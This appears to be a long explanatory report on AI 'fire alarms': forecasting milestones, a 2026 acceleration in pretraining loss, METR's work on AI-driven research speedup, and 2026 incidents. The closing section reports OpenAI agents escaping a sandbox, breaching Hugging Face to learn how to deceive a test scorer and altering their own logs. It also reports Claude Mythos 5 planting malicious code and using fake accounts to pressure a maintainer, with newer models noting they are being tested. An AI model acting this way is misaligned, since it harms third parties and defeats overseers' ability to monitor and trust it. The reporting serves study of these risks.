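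Yudkowsky thought the revision was mostly right, though it is easy to mock as moving the goalposts. People don't know in advance which tasks have shortcuts, and AI's first impressive feats will tend to be on tasks that turn out to have them. A victory at chess is therefore evidence both that AI has improved and that chess was easier than it looked.

Go was a better candidate because it has far too many positions for that kind of search. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed that beating a top professional might take ten years. AlphaGo, built by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. It had learned from human games and from playing itself, which Yudkowsky took as a sign that existing methods were more general than he had thought. But he saw no way to know whether AGI typically comes ten or fifty years after such a victory.

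AlphaGo did affect policy. Within days of its win over Lee Sedol in March 2016, South Korea announced about a trillion won (more than $800 million) of investment in AI. In July 2017, two months after the program beat China's best player, Ke Jie, China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, though it would probably have done so anyway. Both governments saw a race they might lose, and neither treated AlphaGo's victories as a reason to slow down. Unlike a fire alarm, a landmark in AI does not send everyone in the same direction.

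ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, came closest to a general alarm. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that some people saw it as one because it raised public awareness and a surge of attention to AI safety followed. Expert forecasts also changed. In a 2022 survey that Grace helped run, AI researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later, the date was 2047. Such a large change in one year counts against the idea that experts would remain in the same state of uncertainty until the end.

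In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but the leading companies did not pause. That autumn President Joe Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs, and 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. ChatGPT made AI a subject leaders could discuss without embarrassment, but it did not produce agreement on what to do.

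### Olympiad mathematics and the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics seemed a harder test because contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad must write original proofs. Christiano, who expects a gradual takeoff, gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal there by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. A year later two Chinese companies announced perfect scores, as AFP reported in "AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest" (July 2026).

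The gold medals embarrassed forecasters but had little visible effect on policy. Two days after Google's announcement, the US government published a national plan to speed up AI development, which it had been preparing for months. Skeptics could also point out that the Olympiad is a contest for high school students, with problems that have known answers.

They could not say this about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (November 2026). He had written it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis"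 (November 2026).

Few AI achievements have been so clearly real, since anyone with enough computing power could check the proof. But unlike the photographs of missiles in Cuba, it revealed no threat and created no deadline. Three days after its release, the UN secretary-general called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year" (November 2026). Public concern had been growing since September for other reasons, so it is hard to know whether the proof influenced the call.

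The proof need not have changed many experts' minds about AGI either. Ten days earlier, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) had described a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by AI agents. A formal proof is about as easy to verify as a result can be, so someone who holds this view can fully accept the proof and still think that AI is far from doing research by itself. Analysts explained away the Soviet lumber ships in 1962 in much the same way, though in this case the skeptics may be right.

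Some of the disagreement is about how technology changes society and what "AI" refers to, rather than what AI can do. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AGI would transform society come largely from different philosophies of technological change. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, denies that the term refers to a coherent set of technologies. She regards programs that play chess, predict protein shapes and produce text as unrelated products under one marketing label. Someone who accepts this has no reason to see chess, Go and the Riemann hypothesis as milestones in the progress of a single technology.

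Political groups can also react very differently to the same news. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, argues that the political left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI and has convinced itself that it is something to mock and ignore. If so, a landmark could become common knowledge among people who follow AI while much of the public dismissed it as marketing.

Yudkowsky's prediction about feats of skill has therefore held up well so far, though he was wrong about at least one detail. Conversation with an AI became impressive years ago, as an early sign whose meaning people could dispute. There is less evidence so far about how people would respond to other kinds of signs. A trend break in a measurement could be better evidence of how fast AI is advancing, and a harmful incident that served as a warning shot could be better evidence of danger.

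### Partial alarms

Grace agrees that social pressure makes people too slow to respond to risks, but doubts that they need a single alarm to overcome it. Real fire alarms don't have that effect. In a filmed repetition of the smoke experiment, people who sat with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited until someone in a safety vest told them to leave. If people often ignore an alarm, it cannot create common knowledge that everyone should go.

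Grace thinks alarms help in several more ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep, and they give a cautious person something to point to besides a private feeling. In a school or dormitory, they also carry the authority of whoever made the rule that everyone must leave, who had no reason to feel embarrassed because they wrote it long before any smoke appeared.

Each of these can work to varying degrees. Grace's examples for AI include a survey in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. A worried official can cite that figure instead of relying on personal judgment. A famous scientist's public warning helps similarly because someone else has already taken the social risk.

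Grace also points to dangers that people acted on without a single decisive event. A few biologists worried about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and their concern led to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on safety rules. Concern about the ozone layer also began with a small group of scientists, and several countries banned some of the responsible chemicals after a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences.

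In this account, one person's decision to leave makes it easier for the next. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much such a process can depend on small differences. In a smoky room of 100 people, the first might be willing to leave alone, the second after one other person has left, the third after two, and so on. All 100 would then leave. But if the second person needed to see two others leave, only the first would go. The two crowds have almost identical opinions, so it would be hard to tell them apart with a survey.

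The model supports Grace's view that partial alarms are worth having, since a little more evidence might have moved the second person. It also explains why nobody can count on these alarms. A concerned group may grow until governments act, or it may stall for reasons unrelated to the danger.

*Pulling the Fire Alarm*, a post from the summer of 2026, describes one person reaching such a threshold. The writer, a software engineer, gave several reasons, including an employer's instruction to stop writing code by hand and an AI's solution to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. The engineer planned to put serious effort into AI safety and to quadruple some very small donations. The engineer published the post partly because they doubted that a shared signal would ever come and hoped others would follow.

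Grace's alternative needs time. The debates over DNA and the ozone layer lasted years, and a takeoff might be over sooner. Grace concedes that the usual exchange of warnings and doubts "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge", and suspects that for AI it will lead people to act too late. Grace and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about what to do next. Yudkowsky wanted people to stop waiting for a signal, while Grace wants them to read the available signals, correct for social pressure, and build better alarms, since somebody had to design and install even real fire alarms.

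### If people and organizations set the pace

Kapoor and colleagues raise a different doubt about the emergency. They regard AI as a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organizations change will limit its effects on society more than its capabilities will. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on an earlier version of this position, Narayanan expected the transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

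If they are right about most effects, society would have less need for a fire alarm. Workers, schools and courts would meet the changes one at a time, and people would notice mistakes while there was still time to correct them. People would still be tempted to delay, as in any creeping crisis, but the slow exchange of evidence that Grace describes could keep up with the changes.

Slow adoption protects much less against harm that doesn't require others' cooperation. A hospital has to approve a new treatment before patients receive it, but a cyberattack needs no such approval. An AI company can also use a new model for its own research without waiting for other organizations to change. People who judged the danger by whether hospitals and courts still looked normal would therefore be falsely reassured.

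If human institutions adapt more slowly than AI improves, the governments responsible for an emergency response will probably be slow too. Slow adaptation would make a sudden transformation of the whole economy less likely, but it would also make a timely response to a sudden danger harder.

Kapoor and colleagues do not dismiss that danger. They plan to test regularly whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research, partly to get early warning of self-improvement. They also call resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defense against AI risks. Resilience could help even if nobody recognized the onset in time, like the defenses Betts recommended against surprise attack. But it takes years to build, so governments would have to start without waiting for a trigger.

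## The 2026 acceleration in AI progress and the dispute over what it means

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published a measurement of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The figure had improved slowly for more than three years, then several times as fast from early 2026. Companies rarely release such data, so outsiders had never had a better chance to look for the start of a takeoff in a long series of numbers. Some thought AI had begun to speed up its own development, while others thought OpenAI had solved problems that had held it back for two years.

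### What pretraining loss measures

Companies train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to teach it to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text after the first stage, so a lower loss is better.

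A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. If *p*₁ is the probability it gave to the first token that actually appeared, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on, the loss over *n* tokens is:

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss *L* of ln 2, or about 0.69. Its perplexity, defined as *e*^*L*, would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss.

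OpenAI tested every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, hoped that developers would compare their results and agree on safety limits based on them. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Pachocki's admission that the figures would also show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

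Loss normally falls more slowly as models improve. A 2020 study led by Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, found that loss declines in a regular way as developers use more computing power, and its formula implies a drop of about 8% for each fivefold increase. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, loss would fall by about 8% a year, and the curve would gradually flatten because each year's 8% would be taken from a smaller number.

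### The break in OpenAI's curve

By contrast, OpenAI's curve steepened. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed it for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. On those lines, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. They left out an unreleased model that OpenAI had included in its chart.

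By these lines, the loss fell by less than 0.1 between 2022 and February 2026, and by about 0.12 in the next nine months. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year at the old rate and about 17% a year at the new one.

The sevenfold increase in slope is less certain than the break in the trend. METR later gave a range of four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. The earlier slope is so small that a slight change in it alters the ratio a lot. If the later slope stayed at 0.156, an earlier slope of 0.039 would make the ratio four, and one of 0.016 would make it about ten.

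The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI acknowledged it had only a small amount of test data. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so the loss per token can rise even if a model predicts the text equally well. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the early line would be too flat and the ratio too high. But the change came in 2024, so it cannot have caused a drop that began almost two years later.

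A change in the training data is harder to rule out. A model trained on more code would probably have a lower loss on OpenAI's code, even if it had improved much less at other things.

GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4, but Mowshowitz points out that their pretraining losses differed little. In those years OpenAI's systems learned to work through long problems and reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Nearly all of that progress came from the second stage of training, after pretraining. An official who watched only pretraining loss would have concluded that OpenAI was making little progress.

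### Delayed research and larger training runs

The loss could have begun to fall faster without AI systems helping with the research. The pseudonymous user gw argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, that public information already explained most of the jump. OpenAI had reportedly failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, then described a model code-named Spud, which appeared around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

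On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and trained several larger models in quick succession with computing power it had not been able to use before. The largest training runs take three to four months, by outside estimates. Gw estimated that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, which would have been long enough for overlapping runs. Gw was not certain of this explanation but called it "the null hypothesis to beat" and faulted METR for leaving it out.

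METR's own trend lines make the explanation plausible. Between the two ends of the series, the loss fell by an average of a little under 0.05 a year. Steady research progress at about that pace could have produced the same endpoints if much of it had not reached finished models before 2026. GPT-4.5 also fits this explanation. OpenAI released it a year before the break, and Mowshowitz notes that its loss was similar to that of the later GPT-5.5. GPT-4.5 was larger than the models around it, so OpenAI could evidently reach that loss earlier by training a bigger model.

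Pachocki's post is another reason for caution. He wrote that an AI-driven avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027, which suggests he did not think the 2026 figures already showed one.

But gw's evidence is also indirect. It consists of an executive's description of a product, reports about OpenAI's difficulties and outsiders' guesses about its training schedule. AI systems were writing much of OpenAI's code by early 2026, so they may have helped it work through the backlog. If OpenAI was catching up, the loss should soon fall more slowly, but if AI research assistants were the main cause, it could keep falling quickly as they improved.

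On December 4, Anthropic gave outsiders a loss curve to compare with OpenAI's. METR thought Anthropic's loss had also fallen faster in 2026, but the change was less clear than in OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR suggested this might be partly because OpenAI's loss had been nearly flat beforehand, while Anthropic's had kept declining. The two companies used different test data, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

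The second curve supports gw's view that OpenAI's break looks so sharp because the company had been stuck, but it does not explain why Anthropic also sped up.

OpenAI could settle much of the argument by disclosing how much computing power each of the 13 models used, when its training began, and how the old and new methods compare with equal computing power. If the new methods did much better with the same computing power, larger runs could not be the main explanation. The company would still have to say how much of the work on those methods its AI systems had done.

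### Two indices without a matching break

If models had suddenly begun to improve seven times as fast, their scores on tests might have shown it. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into one number called the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *α*, and then looks for the values that best reproduce the scores:

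score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *α* is 1, a model one unit stronger should score about 73%, and a model two units stronger about 88%. Since most models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, the index can compare two models even if one is too old for the newest benchmarks.

METR has its own index, the METR Capability Index (MCI). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure. Neither index showed a trend break in early 2026 matching the one in OpenAI's loss.

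Three METR researchers offered a possible explanation in a December 5 note. According to Techkoll, they suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens to reason at length before answering. A company can raise its test scores by improving this skill even if its base models hardly get better at prediction. OpenAI may have relied on such gains until 2025 and then on better pretraining. Both indices let models use output tokens freely, so a change in the source of the gains would not show up as a change in how fast scores rise.

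If this is right, OpenAI's overall progress may not have accelerated nearly as much as its loss did. The researchers presented the idea as a hypothesis, and METR had reviewed the note less thoroughly than its formal reports. Researchers could test it by giving old and new models the same small allowance of output tokens. The break should then appear in their scores.

An earlier episode shows how much a test's rules can affect its results. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found that three began rising faster around that time. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models had only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused on in training.

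The 2024 acceleration also did not show up in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that this measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. Techkoll reports that he wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had produced big gains on the ECI with almost no change in loss, and concluded that loss misses much of what makes models capable. A government that had chosen the ECI as its alarm would have caught the 2024 acceleration but missed the 2026 one, and the reverse is true for pretraining loss.

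### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Anthropic had already given METR's researchers access to internal data and staff to examine the question, and in November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main conclusion was that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase.

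Some specialists had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt, who researches the risk of losing control of AI, had forecast that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 that year. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic itself had estimated a factor of at least 1.5.

Readers could not check the estimate. The agreement allowed Anthropic to remove confidential information, and METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. As with the decrypted Japanese messages in 1941, there was a real reason for secrecy, but most of the people who might need to act saw the conclusion and very little of the evidence for it. Even METR and Anthropic's own researchers thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

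The published part relied heavily on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out the possibility that the company made one large jump with a model called Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at its old pace. The public models alone don't rule this out. The difference matters because a single improvement can cause a jump, while a lasting increase in pace brings more progress every month than before.

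In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) had Claude replot METR's data in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fit the data well. Dprkay guessed that Anthropic had been moving at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and had reached twice the old pace only recently. Dprkay also noted that the pattern may be noise, since the margins of error are very large. The post quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, though dprkay thinks this might not rule out a one-time jump.

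After METR's report appeared, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist used a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), to offer a more mundane explanation for the change in slope. The ECI scores of OpenAI's models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores did the same only in late 2025. Each company had sped up once, so the leading edge of the industry was not moving four times as fast as before. Nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic's speedup could be the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning, reaching a second company a year later.

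This objection is serious because nobody had attributed the 2024 break to AI doing research, which the systems of the time weren't good enough to do. However, the objection concerns test scores, and reinforcement learning cannot explain a break in pretraining loss, which developers measure before that stage begins. The objection also becomes easier to judge with time, because a company's progress should settle onto a new straight line after a one-time gain. By late 2026, the unreleased models provided some evidence that Anthropic's line was still getting steeper.

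METR's report also contains some support for the skeptics. It quotes 11 Anthropic researchers, and by Dprkay's count, two of them named hiring among the biggest causes of faster progress. Another favored a cause other than AI, but Anthropic had blacked out what it was.

### The missing unit of progress

Everyone in this dispute compares speeds, which requires a scale on which equal steps stand for equal amounts of progress. AI capability has no such scale, unlike time and distance. Suppose that each year's largest earthquake were one magnitude stronger than the last. The magnitude would rise steadily, but the energy released would be about 32 times greater each year. Seismologists can convert one measure into the other, and engineers know which one matters for a building, but nobody has a similar conversion for AI.

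METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of software task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. It doubled about every seven months at first and about every three months after 2024. The ECI tracks many of the same models and ranks them in nearly the same order, but on a chart with a linear scale, the time horizon curves sharply upward while the ECI looks much closer to a straight line.

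Equal multiples of the time horizon are not equally hard to achieve either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

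Better measurement would not remove this difficulty, because even an exact doubling time would not show how much a doubling matters. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that one plausible systematic error in the human completion times could change a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is fairly reliable.

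The distances between models on the ECI depend on the S-shaped curve in its formula. A different curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. People also write new benchmarks in response to new models, so the index partly reflects what test designers found worth measuring. If they introduced harder tests with a wider range of difficulty just as AI accelerated, the index could continue to rise in a straight line.

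Loss has an exact mathematical definition, but its link to ability is unclear. Over a passage of 100 tokens, a fall of 0.022 in loss makes the model about nine times as likely to produce the passage word for word, and a fall of 0.156 makes it about six million times as likely. One rate of progress can therefore be seven times the other or several hundred thousand times, depending on whether one counts by the token or by the passage. Yudkowsky observed, in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

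A sudden break is harder to dismiss on these grounds than a gradual acceleration. Suppose that true capability is some smooth function *f* of the loss *L*. Its rate of change is then:

d*f*/d*t* = *f*′(*L*) × d*L*/d*t*

Suppose capability is a function *f* of loss *L*. At a sharp break in the loss trend, *L* is the same just before and just after, so *f*′(*L*) is too. If loss begins to fall seven times as fast, capability therefore begins to change seven times as fast, whatever the function is. This doesn't hold for a gradual curve, which a different scale can straighten, and with only a few models on either side of February 2026, it is difficult to tell a gradual curve from a sharp break. The argument also fails if capability depends on anything besides loss, and results from reasoning models showed that it does.

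Researchers can avoid part of the problem by measuring the time that AI saves. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Hours are comparable across years, but the pilot tested only one small task with a clear measure of success. It provides little evidence about how quickly a company can choose good research questions or finish a large training run.

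### How much of the research AI already does

Direct evidence about automated research is more relevant to an intelligence explosion than trends in test scores. Chan and colleagues collected the main figures in September 2026. Anthropic reported that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI and Google said they used AI in almost all of their technical work but gave no comparable percentages.

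These shares are weaker evidence of speed than they look. If AI finished a share *s* of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would move 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. That is only about 1.35 times as fast for a share of 26%, twice as fast for 50%, and ten times as fast for 90%. If METR was right that Anthropic's progress had doubled, AI must also have made people considerably faster at the remaining work, or other causes must have contributed.

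The formula also means the last tasks to be automated matter most. Chan and colleagues mention that GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers could solve in hours or days.

The authors then ask whether progress would keep accelerating after AI had taken over all of the research. They write *A* for the quality of AI software and *E* for the effective amount of research labor:

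d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

The exponent *λ* describes how much extra progress additional labor brings, and *β* describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. After full automation, better software supplies the labor, so the model assumes that *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of software quality is then proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*). It rises over time if *λ* is greater than *β*, that is, if *r* = *λ*/*β*, which economists call the returns to research effort, is greater than 1. If *r* is less than 1, progress slows even though the number of automated researchers keeps growing.

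Chan and colleagues take their estimates of *r* from a study by Ho and Whitfill, which gives central values from 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. *λ* averaged 1.40 and *β* averaged 1.01, so each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. At the recent pace of improvement in training efficiency, the first doubling would take about 4.5 months. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months, and by the end progress would be more than ten times faster than it is now.

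The result changes drastically with a different *r*. The table keeps the first doubling at 4.5 months and *β* at 1.01:

| Returns to research effort | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.8 | 15% longer | more than 6 years |
| *r* = 1 | the same | about 3.4 years |
| *r* = 1.4 | 24% shorter | about 1.4 years |

The data do not rule out any of these rows. The 90% ranges for the three areas were 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so only one lies entirely above 1. The estimates may be too high, because computing power grew rapidly throughout the period and some of the progress that looks like researchers' work may have depended on it. Or they may be too low, because they mostly leave out improvements made after pretraining.

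Tom Davidson (2026), one of Chan's coauthors, asked in *Updates from METR report* how METR's findings should change these estimates. He divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI has to supply more research labor, that labor has to increase the total research effort, and that effort has to produce better AI. METR's report made him much more confident in the first link and slightly more confident in the other two.

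A shortage of computing power could limit the second link. Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labor is almost useless without more computing power. Davidson still thinks it quite plausible that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cap progress at several times today's pace. He describes the evidence for continuing acceleration as real but far from overwhelming.

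None of this shows exactly when an intelligence explosion would begin. Chan and colleagues suggest watching the share of research contributions that AI produces and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. They also cite a starting point proposed by other researchers, self-sustaining acceleration, which begins when AI systems could keep speeding up progress even if human labor, computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. Chan and colleagues thought the industry had not reached this point in September 2026 but was probably getting close.

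That is a sensible definition of onset, but nobody can directly observe when it is met. Companies keep hiring people and adding computers, so an analyst would have to estimate how much of the progress came from those inputs and attribute the rest to AI. Even with complete data, two careful analysts could date the onset many months apart.

### How long a break takes to detect

The uncertainty about causes comes on top of a simpler problem. It takes time for a new trend to stand out from the old one. In METR's fit, the two slopes differ by 0.156 − 0.022, or 0.134 a year. Suppose that individual models typically land 0.02 above or below the trend, an assumed figure, and that an analyst wants to see a gap of twice that size. The wait is:

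*t* = (2 × 0.02) / 0.134 ≈ 0.30 years, or about 3.6 months

This was an unusually large break. A mere doubling of the old rate, which is the size of the change METR estimated for Anthropic, would take far longer to notice in such data:

| New rate of fall in loss | Scatter of 0.01 | Scatter of 0.02 | Scatter of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.044 a year (twice the old rate) | 11 months | 22 months | 44 months |
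| 0.156 a year (seven times the old rate) | 1.8 months | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |

The calculation assumes that the analyst already knows the old trend exactly. A single unusual model can also cause a false alarm. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, about 2.3% of models will fall at least two standard deviations below the trend by chance. Among 13 models, there is a 26% chance that at least one will do so even if the trend hasn't changed. The analyst could wait for two such models in a row, which would rarely happen by chance. But OpenAI's 13 models arrived about four months apart on average, so waiting for a second one could double the delay.

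There is a further delay before anything can be measured. A better training method does not affect a finished model's loss until a company completes a training run with it, and dprkay guesses that pretraining advances take three to six months to show up. METR also plotted the models by release date, so whatever changed at OpenAI probably changed before February 2026.

Until the company published its figures, outsiders had only public evidence. In the spring of 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, examined benchmark scores, revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of computing power. Revenue at the leading companies was growing faster, but mainly because Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI. Researchers were noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. The price of computing power might have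 been rising, as one would expect if better algorithms had made chips more valuable. Each signal was compatible with the start of a takeoff but also had an ordinary explanation.

Under the example's assumptions, an analyst inside OpenAI could have noticed the break by about June. The public learned of it in late November, nine months after it began. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be about twice its starting speed nine months after full automation, and ten times its starting speed about eight months later.

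## The AI incidents of 2026 and the decisions that followed

In July 2026, before OpenAI published its loss curve in November, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident had a better chance than any measurement of forcing a decision, because people could see that something had gone wrong without analyzing a trend.

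### Who noticed and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack, which an autonomous AI agent had carried out. On July 16 it announced that it had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but the company did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI claimed responsibility five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

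*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that the company contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems led its staff to the agents. They connected the agents to the attack the next day, about a week after it had peaked between July 11 and 13.

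The company had also missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents caused an outage. A security team repaired the damage, and testing resumed. As in Washington in 1941, different offices held different signals, and the leaders of the July response did not know the significance of what their colleagues had seen in May.

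OpenAI concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may be optimistic, because by then OpenAI had studied the incident closely and knew what to look for.

### How the explanation changed

OpenAI first explained the breach as an attempt to pass a test. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems that measures how well AI can exploit security flaws, and they seemed to have gone to Hugging Face for the answers. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, described a model that tried to steal the answers instead of solving the test. Fortune (2026) reported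 on July 29 that a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

A month later, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, offered a more troubling explanation. OpenAI had given them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their written reasoning. According to Forlini, the agents could already produce the answers without solving the problems, but they worried that the automatic scorer would detect this. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could deceive it, and some of them altered records of their own actions. About 700 agents took part. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to defeat.

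OpenAI's account of the same events puts more emphasis on how hard the test was. The test included 198 problems that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. These were 22% of the total but 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

People could accept these facts and still disagree about how worried to be. If the only problem was that OpenAI had isolated its test poorly, better isolation would fix it. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. But it also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, which suggests that the problem lay partly in the models. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure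 of alignment (how well a model's behavior matches its developers' intentions) as of security.

### The incident at the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, also had an incident that month. In one of its tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access and was running without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. The institute found that no harm had resulted, and published its analysis as "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" (October 2026).

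When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it did not attack less often. This is evidence against the charitable explanation that the model thought the target was imaginary. When researchers asked it separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. In "An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident" (October 2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

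Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their outputs also included more statements that they were being tested. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the drop came from better behavior and how much from better recognition of tests. As models get better at recognizing tests, a test without an attack becomes weaker evidence of safety.

### The first people to act

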